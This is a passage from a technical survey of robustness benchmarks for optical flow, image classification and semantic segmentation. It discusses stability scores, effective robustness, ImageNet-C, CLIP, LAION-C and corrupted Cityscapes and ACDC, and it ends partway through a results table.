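A more serious weakness is that a useless model can be perfectly stable. A flow model that predicts zero motion for every image gets a perfect score of 0 on all 20 corruptions. It is harder to notice when a model systematically underestimates motion, which also makes it look more stable than it should, because halving every vector it predicts halves its EPE-based score. Oei and colleagues acknowledge that constant output is "as robust as inaccurate" and publish the stability scores next to each model's accuracy on the clean Spring images.

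### Why not compare with the true flow?

An alternative is to measure the error of predictions on corrupted images against the true flow, as mCE does for labels. Most users care about this error, and a model can't minimize it by predicting the same flow for every image. It also rewards predictions that improve under corruption, which a stability score penalizes.

Oei and colleagues have two main objections to measuring robustness by the error against the true flow on corrupted images. This error mixes accuracy with robustness, so a generally poor model and a good but fragile one can get the same score. Testers would also have to decide how each corruption changes the true flow, which is unclear for rain, snow and elastic transformation. A stability score only partly avoids that decision, because if a corruption adds real motion to the scene, a perfectly accurate model has to change its prediction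 and gets a worse score.

The two approaches are closer than this dispute suggests, at least for accurate models. If the corruption leaves the true flow unchanged, the triangle inequality limits the error on the corrupted images:

$$|R_{EPE} - EPE_{clean}| \;\le\; EPE_{corrupted} \;\le\; R_{EPE} + EPE_{clean}$$

The flow network SEA-RAFT has a clean error of 0.36 pixels and an average stability score of 2.96, so its average error under corruption would lie between 2.60 and 3.32 pixels. The older network SPyNet has a clean error of 4.16 and a stability score of 4.29, so its average error under corruption could be anywhere from 0.13 to 8.45 pixels. Stability is therefore a good substitute for accuracy under corruption only when the model is accurate on clean images.

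In rain, a high score could just mean that a model tracks the drops. To test this, Oei and colleagues recalculated the scores without the rain pixels, which they defined as those whose values differed from the clean image by more than a threshold. With the strictest threshold, they excluded every pixel that the rain had altered, about 90% of the image. The scores changed by at most 5%, and most models kept their rank. In snow, the scores fell by up to 25%.

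Predictions for the remaining background pixels changed nearly as much as those elsewhere. If the models had only been tracking the drops, these pixels should have had much lower scores, so the rain disturbs the estimated motion of the scene behind it. This is good evidence that the score measures a real fault in today's models. However, the score would be unfair to a future model that tracked the drops and got the background right.

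### Twenty scores, one ranking

RobustSpring gives each model 20 stability scores, one for each corruption, and Oei and colleagues combine them in three ways, including the mean and the median. The mean is sensitive to a few very bad results. The median is not, but it is too insensitive for some purposes, because a model's nine worst scores could all double without changing it. If those nine include rain, snow and fog, the median is a poor basis for choosing a model for a car.

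Their third rule is the Schulze method, a method from voting theory that treats each corruption as a voter. For every pair of models, it counts the corruptions on which each has the lower score. SEA-RAFT, for example, is more stable than the flow network GMFlow on 14 corruptions and less stable on 6. These counts can form a cycle. Suppose X beats Y on 12 of the 20 corruptions, Y beats Z on 13, and Z beats X on 11. The method then compares chains of these wins, where a chain's strength is the smallest count in it. The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 12, and the strongest chain from Z to X has a strength of 11, so X ranks above Z. The same calculation puts X above Y and Y above Z.

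The rules produce quite different rankings of the nine flow models. The table gives each score with the model's place in brackets.

| Model | Mean EPE-based score | Median EPE-based score | Schulze | Mean share of pixels moved by over 1 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 2.96 (1) | 1.20 (1) | 1 | 17.5% (1) |
| GMFlow | 2.98 (2) | 1.92 (5) | 5 | 40.9% (9) |
| MS-RAFT+ | 3.62 (3) | 1.71 (4) | 2 | 23.4% (6) |
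| FlowFormer | 3.77 (4) | 2.14 (6) | 6 | 21.5% (5) |
| GMA | 4.03 (5) | 1.39 (2) | 3 | 21.5% (4) |
| SPyNet | 4.29 (6) | 2.82 (9) | 7 | 38.3% (8) |
| RAFT | 5.64 (7) | 2.60 (7) | 9 | 20.2% (3) |
| FlowNet2 | 7.01 (8) | 1.47 (3) | 4 | 18.8% (2) |
| PWC-Net | 7.25 (9) | 2.77 (8) | 8 | 31.7% (7) |

SEA-RAFT ranks first under every rule. (RobustSpring states in its text that GMA has the best median, but its tables list 1.39 for GMA and 1.20 for SEA-RAFT.) GMFlow ranks second by the mean, fifth by the median and by the Schulze method, and last by the share of flow vectors that change by more than 1 pixel. Its predictions change slightly almost everywhere but rarely by a very large amount. Under pixelation, for example, 68% of its vectors change by more than 1 pixel, but the average change is 1.96 pixels. In rain and snow, where other models have their largest scores, GMFlow has the lowest EPE-based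 scores of the nine models.

FlowNet2 is the opposite case. Rain and snow contribute about three quarters of the total used to compute its mean, and without them it would be among the more stable models. Whether it is robust therefore depends on the weather where it will be used, which no rule for combining the scores can determine.

The median roughly approximates the Schulze method here and is more practical to use. Adding a model to the benchmark doesn't change the other models' medians, but it does require recalculating the Schulze ranking.

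### Accuracy beyond the trend

When the test images come from a different dataset, they usually have no clean versions, so testers can't calculate stability or a resilience rate as defined above. They can compare a model's accuracy on the two datasets, but more accurate models tend to do better on both. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the difficulty with two invented classifiers. The first classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new dataset, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5.

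Their solution, effective robustness, asks whether a model does better on the new data than its ordinary accuracy predicts. They test many models on both datasets and fit a line to the results after a logit transformation:

$$logit(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}, \qquad \beta(x) = expit\big(a \cdot logit(x) + b\big)$$

Here x is the in-distribution accuracy, β(x) is the predicted out-of-distribution accuracy, a and b are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit is the inverse of logit. Effective robustness is the observed out-of-distribution accuracy minus β(x). The logit transformation stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so the prediction can never exceed 100%, whereas a straight line fitted to the untransformed accuracies could.

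Suppose the fit has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1. A model with an in-distribution accuracy of 0.80 has a logit of ln 4, or 1.386. Subtracting 1 gives 0.386, and applying expit gives a predicted accuracy of 0.595 on the new data. If the model actually reaches 0.65, its effective robustness is +5.5 points. A model with an in-distribution accuracy of 0.90 has a predicted accuracy of 0.768. If it reaches 0.75, its effective robustness is −1.8 points, although it is 10 points more accurate on the new data than the first model.

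A model can also gain effective robustness while losing accuracy on both datasets. If a new training method lowers the first model's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.60 in-distribution and from 0.65 to 0.50 on the new dataset, the line now predicts only 0.356 on the new dataset, so effective robustness rises to +14.4 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy that a method causes, which is −15 points here. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) likewise describes the ideal model as one with high effective robustness and high out-of-distribution accuracy.

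### Effective robustness for optical flow

End-point error has no upper limit, so it doesn't fit into the logit formula. Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss, in *On the Generalization of Optical Flow*, use the weighted area under the curve (WAUC) instead. It combines the share of pixels within each of 100 error thresholds, from 0.05 to 5 pixels, and gives stricter thresholds more weight:

$$WAUC = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k \, IR_{k/20}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k}, \qquad w_k = 1 - \frac{k-1}{100}$$

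IR at k/20 is the inlier rate, the share of pixels whose flow error is at most k/20 pixels. A pixel with no error contributes 1 to the average, one with an error of 1 pixel contributes 0.66, one with an error of 2.5 pixels contributes 0.26, and one with an error above 5 pixels contributes 0. An error of 6 pixels therefore counts the same as an error of 60. This keeps a few very large errors from dominating the average, but it also hides their size, which may matter for a robot that relies on the flow.

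Bauer and colleagues chose WAUC because, with this measure, accuracy on FlyingThings3D, their in-distribution dataset, better predicts accuracy on other datasets. Of five measures, WAUC gives the highest correlation between FlyingThings3D and the new dataset in four of six cases, and the highest average correlation. For Spring, the correlation is only 0.04 with end-point error. With WAUC it is 0.67, which still leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, so the line from which residuals are measured predicts accuracy on Spring rather loosely.

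To check whether the score depends on how a model is trained, they also trained RAFT several times with different batch sizes, learning rates and other settings. Accuracy varied between runs, but the results on one driving dataset lay almost parallel to the fitted line, so effective robustness barely changed. On some other datasets the results were less closely parallel to the line, though models of similar accuracy still had similar scores.

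### Which models define the trend?

A model's residual depends on which models were used to fit the line. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 standard ImageNet classifiers, leaving out models with special robustness training or much more training data, so a residual of zero means "as robust as an ordinary model". Bauer and colleagues had only 20 optical flow models and fitted the line to all of them, so zero means "typical of these 20". If 19 models lay exactly on a line and the twentieth were 20 points below it, including that model would lower the line by roughly 1 point and give the other 19 positive residuals. A 1-point shift is large for Bauer and colleagues' flow models, because half of them have average residuals within about a point of zero. Bauer and colleagues warn that such a small group may skew the fit.

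The line can also be inaccurate outside the range of accuracy where most models lie. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) added simple classifiers, such as nearest neighbours and random forests, to plots of neural networks. The simple classifiers were fairly close to the networks' line on four of the new datasets but less close on three others. A low-accuracy model's effective robustness may therefore be an artefact of extending the line too far.

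A further problem is that "in-distribution" has no single meaning for models trained on different datasets. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. They tested both groups on ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of ImageNet's test set. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when they predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models did when they predicted it from accuracy on held-out YFCC images. Models tend to score lower on a test set that doesn't match their training data, and using that lower score reduces the predicted accuracy and raises the residual.

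Their remedy is to predict from both accuracies at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

$$\beta(x, y) = expit\big(w_x\, logit(x) + w_y\, logit(y) + b\big)$$

They also compared ImageNet models with models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images. On a newer version of CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models' average effective robustness fell from 3.9 points with the line to 0.6 with the plane, so most of their apparent advantage came from the choice of test set. But fitting the plane well requires many more models than fitting the line, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets.

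Bauer and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only checkpoints from the same stage of training. Flow models usually train on a fixed sequence of datasets, and checkpoints from different stages follow different fitted lines. With the fit restricted to one stage, the scores reflect model design rather than the amount of data, except for SEA-RAFT, which had extra pretraining on another dataset. However, every new test dataset or training stage needs its own fit, and scores from different fits are not directly comparable.

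## What has image classification shown?

By 2019, newer classifiers did better on ImageNet-C than older ones, but mostly because they were better classifiers in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7% for ResNet-50, compared with 100% for AlexNet by definition. Error on clean images fell proportionally more, from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error first, was 105%, so the corruptions raised its error slightly more than they raised AlexNet's.

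Progress also varied by type of corruption. ResNet-50's error rate was 57% of AlexNet's on images with changed brightness, but 89% on images with frosted-glass blur. VGG-19, a network from 2014, made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but slightly more on pixelated ones.

Some designs handle corruption better than their clean accuracy explains. DenseNet-121, which feeds each layer the outputs of many earlier ones, had a higher clean error than ResNet-50, at 25.6%, but a lower mCE, at 73.4%. ResNeXt-50, which splits each layer's work among parallel branches, had an mCE of 68.2%. The larger ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that extra capacity and redundancy make such networks more stable.

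### Scores in 2026

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method and compares it with ordinary versions of common networks. The results for the ordinary versions are fairly representative of mid-sized models on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-3DCC, which applies 12 corruptions from Kar and colleagues' 3D suite to ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-3DCC |
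|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4 | 86.2 | 82.8 |
| VGG-19 | 73.9 | 81.6 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 73.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7 | 66.5 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern training | 84.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

The models rank in the same order in all three columns, so robustness still largely follows clean accuracy. Modern training, which includes stronger data augmentation, lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C by 10 points without changing the architecture.

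Corruption still lowers accuracy substantially. ResNet-50 labels 39.2% of the corrupted images correctly. If errors scale with mCE, ConvNeXt-Base labels about 57% of them correctly, compared with 84% of clean images.

One model's advantage over another on 2D corruptions can shrink on 3D ones. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ViT-Tiny and MobileViT-S have similar clean accuracy (84.5% and 85.4%). ViT-Tiny's mean corruption error (mCE) is 12.6 points lower on the 2D corruptions but only 6.6 points lower on the 3D ones.

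### New photographs of the same classes

Corrupting an existing photograph leaves the object, its pose and its background as they were. Three well-known datasets replace the photographs themselves.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a new test set designed to differ from the original as little as possible. They repeated the original collection process, taking images from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used. Paid online workers picked the images that showed each class, and the researchers kept 10,000. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set than on the original. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

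One possible cause was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images. In that case, the newest models should have improved little on the new images. Recht and colleagues found the opposite:

$$acc_{new} = 1.11 \cdot acc_{old} - 20.2\%$$

Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set came with a gain of roughly 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Overfitting to the test set is therefore an unlikely explanation, although these results don't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new set by the same amount.

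The more likely cause is that the new images are harder. Recht and colleagues built three versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool, which differed in how often workers had selected each image as an example of its class. With an average selection rate of 73%, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. At 85% it fell by 3.2 points, and at 93% it rose by 2.1. The labels were correct in all three versions, so a seemingly minor choice about which correctly labeled images to keep changed accuracy by about 14 points.

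The first version was supposed to match the original test set, but this was difficult. With only about ten workers per image, some unclear photographs got high selection rates by luck. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a reanalysis that corrects for such biases and reduces the drop to 3.6 points. The stable ranking of models is therefore better established than the size of the drop.

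ObjectNet changes much more about the images. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to photograph household objects with specified backgrounds, orientations and viewpoints. For example, a chair might lie on its side on a bed, which is rare in web photographs. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Models' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

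ImageNet-R replaces photographs with paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects. ImageNet's creators had told their workers to leave out drawings and paintings. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues searched for renditions, mostly on Flickr, then had paid workers and graduate students check the results. They kept 30,000 images in 200 classes, chosen partly so that errors would be obvious mistakes rather than confusions between similar classes, such as two terrier breeds. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of the original photographs in these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

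These datasets change several things at once. To test changes separately, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of business from Google StreetView images of North American shopfronts. Error rates changed little on photographs from other years or an older camera, but roughly doubled on shopfronts in France, where the architecture and shop designs look different.

### Accuracy on the line

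Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the drops are so regular. Each image has a difficulty τ, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each classifier has a skill s, and its chance of labelling an image correctly is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over the images, its accuracy is

$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

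Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, removes the curve and leaves a linear function of skill. Because a model has the same skill on both test sets, its two accuracies satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{new}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{old}) + v$$

where u and v depend only on the test sets. If the new images are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, u is 1 and every model drops by the same amount on the probit scale.

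The ImageNetV2 results come close to this. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a drop of 0.31 on the probit scale, and the best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop of 0.36. Recht and colleagues take the better models' smaller losses in percentage points as a sign of greater robustness. This advantage disappears on the probit scale, so it may only reflect the fact that a given probit shift changes accuracy by more percentage points near 50%.

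In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on several variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs. The relation held across architectures, training set sizes and training durations.

The relation was much weaker for tissue scans from different hospitals and for some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues explain the exceptions with a theoretical model in which the data follow normal distributions. In this model, a linear trend appears if the shift scales the variation in the data by the same factor in every direction. Gaussian noise adds equal variance in all directions, including those in which clean images hardly vary. Two classifiers that are equally accurate on clean images can rely on those directions to different degrees, so noise affects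 them differently.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, looking for models with effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy under dataset shift than their standard test accuracy would predict. Most methods intended to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on natural dataset shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left large accuracy gaps.

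The amount of data alone doesn't explain that exception. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as the usual training set, and its error on ImageNet-R fell only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Some data augmentation methods reduced this error more, so methods other than adding data can also raise a model above the trend.

### Why did CLIP leave the line?

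CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pairs of web images and captions. One network turns images into vectors and another does the same for text, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. CLIP can classify a picture without training on ImageNet's labels by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the best match.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP, compared a large version with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

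| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |

Part of the difference is because CLIP hadn't been adapted to ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues trained a new final layer for it on ImageNet, its accuracy there rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* similarly found that pretrained models have effective robustness partway through fine-tuning and lose it by the end.

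The choice of reference test set also matters, because ImageNet isn't in-distribution for CLIP. When Shi and colleagues used several in-distribution test sets together to predict accuracy under dataset shift, the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested another possible cause, the captions, by recovering the original Flickr text for more than 400,000 ImageNet images and training CLIP-style models on the image-text pairs. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same images. Fang and colleagues also tested the size of the training set, the training objective and the use of text at test time, and concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause.

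Varied training images might help by teaching a model more general features, or simply by including pictures like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, until its closest matches to each test set were no closer than ImageNet's. CLIP models trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests but still performed well overall, so near-copies can't explain most of CLIP's performance on these tests.

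In 2024, however, Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied a stricter filter that removed whole styles. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on renditions. Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP needs training examples of the same kind as the test images, though not near-copies of them. Its score on ImageNet-R is therefore poor evidence that it could handle a style missing from its training data.

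### Corruptions that the web doesn't contain

The same doubt applies to ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed images like those in the benchmark. They therefore designed six distortions that should rarely occur on the web, each at five strengths.

- Mosaic replaces square tiles of the image with small photographs of similar average colour.
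- Glitched shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short, coloured strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers scatters 100 to 1,200 patches of other photographs over it.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

Li and colleagues applied these distortions to ImageNet validation images from 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave 131,040 test images. LAION-C was further from LAION than ImageNet-C was, at about 70 compared with 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections.

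The LAION-C paper also argues that the dataset is less familiar to models because they do worse on it. That is weaker evidence, since an image can be hard without being unfamiliar. For example, the stickers hide 92% of the object at the highest strength. The fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. Training on the distortions raised one large model's accuracy on the strongest vertical lines from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the images still contained enough information, which the model had not learned to use before fine-tuning.

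Nineteen students looked at distorted images for 2.5 seconds each, then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table compares their accuracy with that of EVA-Giant, the best model overall.

| Distortion | EVA-Giant | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
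| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Mean | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming people. The average supports them, but EVA-Giant's lead over the best person comes entirely from the last three distortions, and the best person was ahead on the first three. The "best person" score also combines results from different people, because each student saw only two of the distortions.

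Some of the models' success probably comes from the background. If stickers cover almost all of a boat, a few visible patches of water may be enough for a correct guess. Relying on the water can be useful, but it isn't the same as recognising the boat, and it would fail for a boat on a trailer.

People and models also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, the agreement between two observers beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

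$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a person is right on 50% of images and a model on 70%, p_e is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. If they are both right or both wrong on 65% of images, κ is 0.3. The highest measured value was about 0.45. A value of 1 would mean that both make errors on exactly the same images.

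Training on web data gave no clear advantage among the smaller models. Two base-size vision transformers had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 85.4% and 85.5%. On LAION-C, the one pretrained on two billion LAION images scored 36.4%, and the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored 47.1%. The ImageNet-21K model also divides images into smaller patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

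GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Both are general-purpose models from 2024 that their developers have since replaced, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. A model's ranking on ImageNet-C still helps predict its ranking on LAION-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so they order about 83% of model pairs the same way.

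### When does robustness appear during training?

Most studies test only fully trained models. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a ResNet-18's internal features for clean and corrupted versions of the same images throughout training. In the first layers, the similarity between the two sets of features was highest early in training and then fell steadily. The deeper layers showed no steady decline.

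They then tested whether preserving the early state helps. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% when they stopped updating the first layers of a ResNet-50 early in training and trained the rest as usual. It reached 43.1% when they reset the first layers to an earlier state partway through training and then changed them only slowly.

The gains extended to 3D corruptions but varied widely between networks. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, freezing the first layers of a Wide ResNet-50 lowered its mCE on the 3D corruptions from 83.3% to 72.5%, but also reduced its clean accuracy by 0.7 points. For MobileNetV2, mCE improved by only 1 point.

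Yang and colleagues froze the first layers at different times, from epoch 0 to epoch 40. The network was more robust than the baseline in every case, though slightly less so when the layers were frozen later. At epoch 0, these layers still have their random starting weights, so the result fits poorly with the idea that they learn robust features and later lose them. The experiments are better evidence that prolonged training of the first layers harms robustness.

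## How well does segmentation hold up?

Kamann and Rother ran the first broad test of segmentation models on corrupted images. They applied 19 corruptions to the validation images of Cityscapes (500), PASCAL VOC 2012 (1,449 everyday photographs) and ADE20K (2,000), which produced almost 400,000 images. Sixteen of the corruptions come from ImageNet-C and its extra set. They added a blur modelled on real lenses, lens distortion, and a more realistic kind of noise.

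Kamann and Rother mainly studied DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network with three parts. A backbone extracts features from the image, a middle module combines these features at several scales, and a decoder turns the result into a label for every pixel. The backbone is replaceable, so they trained versions with six different backbones on clean images. They also tested other networks. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes in percent. The first three rows are DeepLabv3+ with different backbones, and the last column averages all 19 corruptions.

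| Model | Clean | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Snow | Fog | Mean of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 49.0 | 6.4 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 47.4 | 35.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 56.3 | 13.2 | 37.4 | 11.9 | 55.1 | 42.9 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 60.9 | 14.9 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 46.8 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 53.2 | 11.0 | 21.4 | 8.4 | 34.4 | 37.2 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 58.4 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 67.9 | 41.7 |

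Noise and snow do by far the most damage, even though the noise scores cover only the three mildest severities. Kamann and Rother argue that corruptions that destroy texture, such as noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression, hurt more than those that partly preserve it. This explanation fits the results only loosely, since blur also removes texture but does less damage. Noise and snow may hurt more because they add false texture, which a network can misclassify as a surface.

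The testers' own noise model makes dark pixels noisier than bright ones, as real cameras do. Xception-71 scored an mIoU of 50.2% with this noise. The difference between the two kinds of noise depends on how strong the testers made each one, but 14.9% is probably too low an estimate of mIoU for ordinary grainy photographs.

Kamann and Rother concluded that robustness usually rises with performance on clean images. This holds within DeepLabv3+, where the backbones that do better on clean images also lose less under corruption. The average loss is 36.6 points with MobileNet-V2, 34.2 with ResNet-101 and 31.8 with Xception-71. But PSPNet and GSCNN, which have different designs, beat every DeepLabv3+ version in the table on clean images and still lose more, an average of 41.6 and 39.2 points respectively. GSCNN's average also covers large differences between corruptions, since it is the best of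 the five models in fog and the worst in Gaussian noise.

### A module that helped only on clean images

DeepLabv3+ normally combines information from several scales with a module called atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP). Its filters sample points 6, 12 or 18 positions apart, which lets them cover a large area with few weights. An automated search for the module with the highest accuracy on clean images produced an alternative, the Dense Prediction Cell.

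Kamann and Rother swapped it in and retrained the network. With Xception-71 on Cityscapes, the swap raised clean mIoU from 78.6% to 78.8%, but lowered it from 14.9% to 7.3% under Gaussian noise, from 10.8% to 2.8% under impulse noise, and from 40.2% to 32.0% under JPEG compression. The mean over all 19 corruptions fell from 46.8% to 43.6%, so a developer who tested only on clean images would have picked the less robust version.

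They suspect that the search overfitted to clean images, but some of their other variants make other explanations possible. Replacing the backbone's spaced filters with ordinary ones, a change that no search produced, cut the score under Gaussian noise to 7.7%, nearly as low as with the Dense Prediction Cell. Removing ASPP without a replacement raised the score to 18.5%, even though clean mIoU dropped by 4.7 points. Scores under heavy noise seem sensitive to almost any change in the network, so one bad result from one searched module is weak evidence against automated search in general.

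The size of the effect also depends on the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, the Dense Prediction Cell increased Xception-71's degradation under corruption (1 − mIoU) by 6% on average, but on ADE20K by only 1%. Kamann and Rother point out that DeepLabv3+ performs much worse on ADE20K to begin with, reaching at most 42.5% mIoU, and think design choices matter more once a model works well.

### Are newer models more robust?

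Transformers have since replaced convolutional networks in many segmentation models. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels with small filters, while a transformer lets each patch of the image draw on information from all the others. In the 2021 paper that introduced it, the transformer model SegFormer was much more robust than DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes-C, the corrupted version of Cityscapes.

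*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests that claim on a larger scale, with 76 segmentation checkpoints and the 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. It summarizes each model by its worst result:

$$GAM_3 = \min_{c}\; mIoU_{c,3}$$

Here c runs over the corruptions and 3 is the severity. This is a harsh summary that, for the table above, would give GSCNN 5.5%, its score under Gaussian noise, and ignore its 67.9% in fog. The minimum suits a developer who needs a model that never fails badly, but one corruption can decide the whole ranking. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports that the main findings also hold for averages.

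Newer models do better on clean ADE20K images, but their worst-case scores have improved more slowly. InternImage, a large backbone from 2023, has some of the best clean and worst-case scores, yet its performance still drops a lot under corruption. DeepLabV3, the predecessor of DeepLabv3+, does reasonably well on clean images and badly on corrupted ones. Clean accuracy is therefore at best a rough guide to robustness. The relationship between the two is described as "some correlation" in the discussion of the results, but as strong in the summary table.

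Transformer backbones were clearly more robust than convolutional ones, but the comparison counts InternImage as a transformer even though it relies on a flexible form of convolution. In the study's object-detection experiments, ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone, was about as robust as the transformers. Some of the transformers' advantage may therefore come from newer training methods and better overall design.

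A segmentation model's number of parameters correlates moderately with its clean accuracy and more weakly with its robustness. When the same designs were trained and tested separately on ADE20K and Cityscapes, their clean scores on the two datasets agreed closely, but their worst-case scores correlated only weakly. The most robust design on ADE20K may therefore not be the most robust on street scenes.

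A network that scores higher on clean images can even lose more points on corrupted ones. Foggy Cityscapes adds synthetic fog to Cityscapes images according to distance. In its densest version (β = 0.02 per metre), 82% of an object's light gets through at 10 metres and 37% at 50. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) reports results in this fog for two small networks meant for real-time use. BiSeNetV2 falls from 69.1% to 54.2% and DDRNet from 77.8% to 56.1%, which cuts DDRNet's lead from 8.7 points to 1.9.

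### Photographing bad weather twice

Real fog differs from rendered fog, and images of it are hard to label because people can't see through it. ACDC, the best-known dataset of real images taken in adverse conditions, solves this by pairing each one with a reference image of the same place in normal conditions. To collect the pairs, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove through Switzerland in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, then drove the same routes again by day in clear weather. They matched the two GPS tracks as whole sequences, which handles loops in the route better than finding the nearest point for each frame.

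Annotators first labelled what they could identify in the adverse image alone and left the rest blank. They then used the reference image and the surrounding video to fill in the gaps and correct mistakes. For example, a patch of white at the edge of a snowy street might stay blank at first and be labelled "road" once the reference image shows asphalt there. Annotation took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

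ACDC has 4,006 labelled images, about 1,000 for each of its four conditions, with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. Half form a test set with secret labels, and no location appears in both the training and test images. Before ACDC, the largest collection was part of BDD100K, an American driving dataset. Sakaridis and colleagues found only 1,346 images with any of the four conditions among BDD100K's 10,000 segmentation images, and its labels for dark or unclear regions contain serious errors.

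The reference images show different traffic from a slightly different viewpoint, so testers can't compare predictions on the two images pixel by pixel, as they can with a clean image and its corrupted copy.

### Scores in fog, at night, in rain and in snow

The table shows mIoU on ACDC's test set for three networks, each trained once on Cityscapes and once on ACDC. The values in the last column are calculated from all pixels pooled together, so they aren't averages of the other four columns.

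| Model | Training data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
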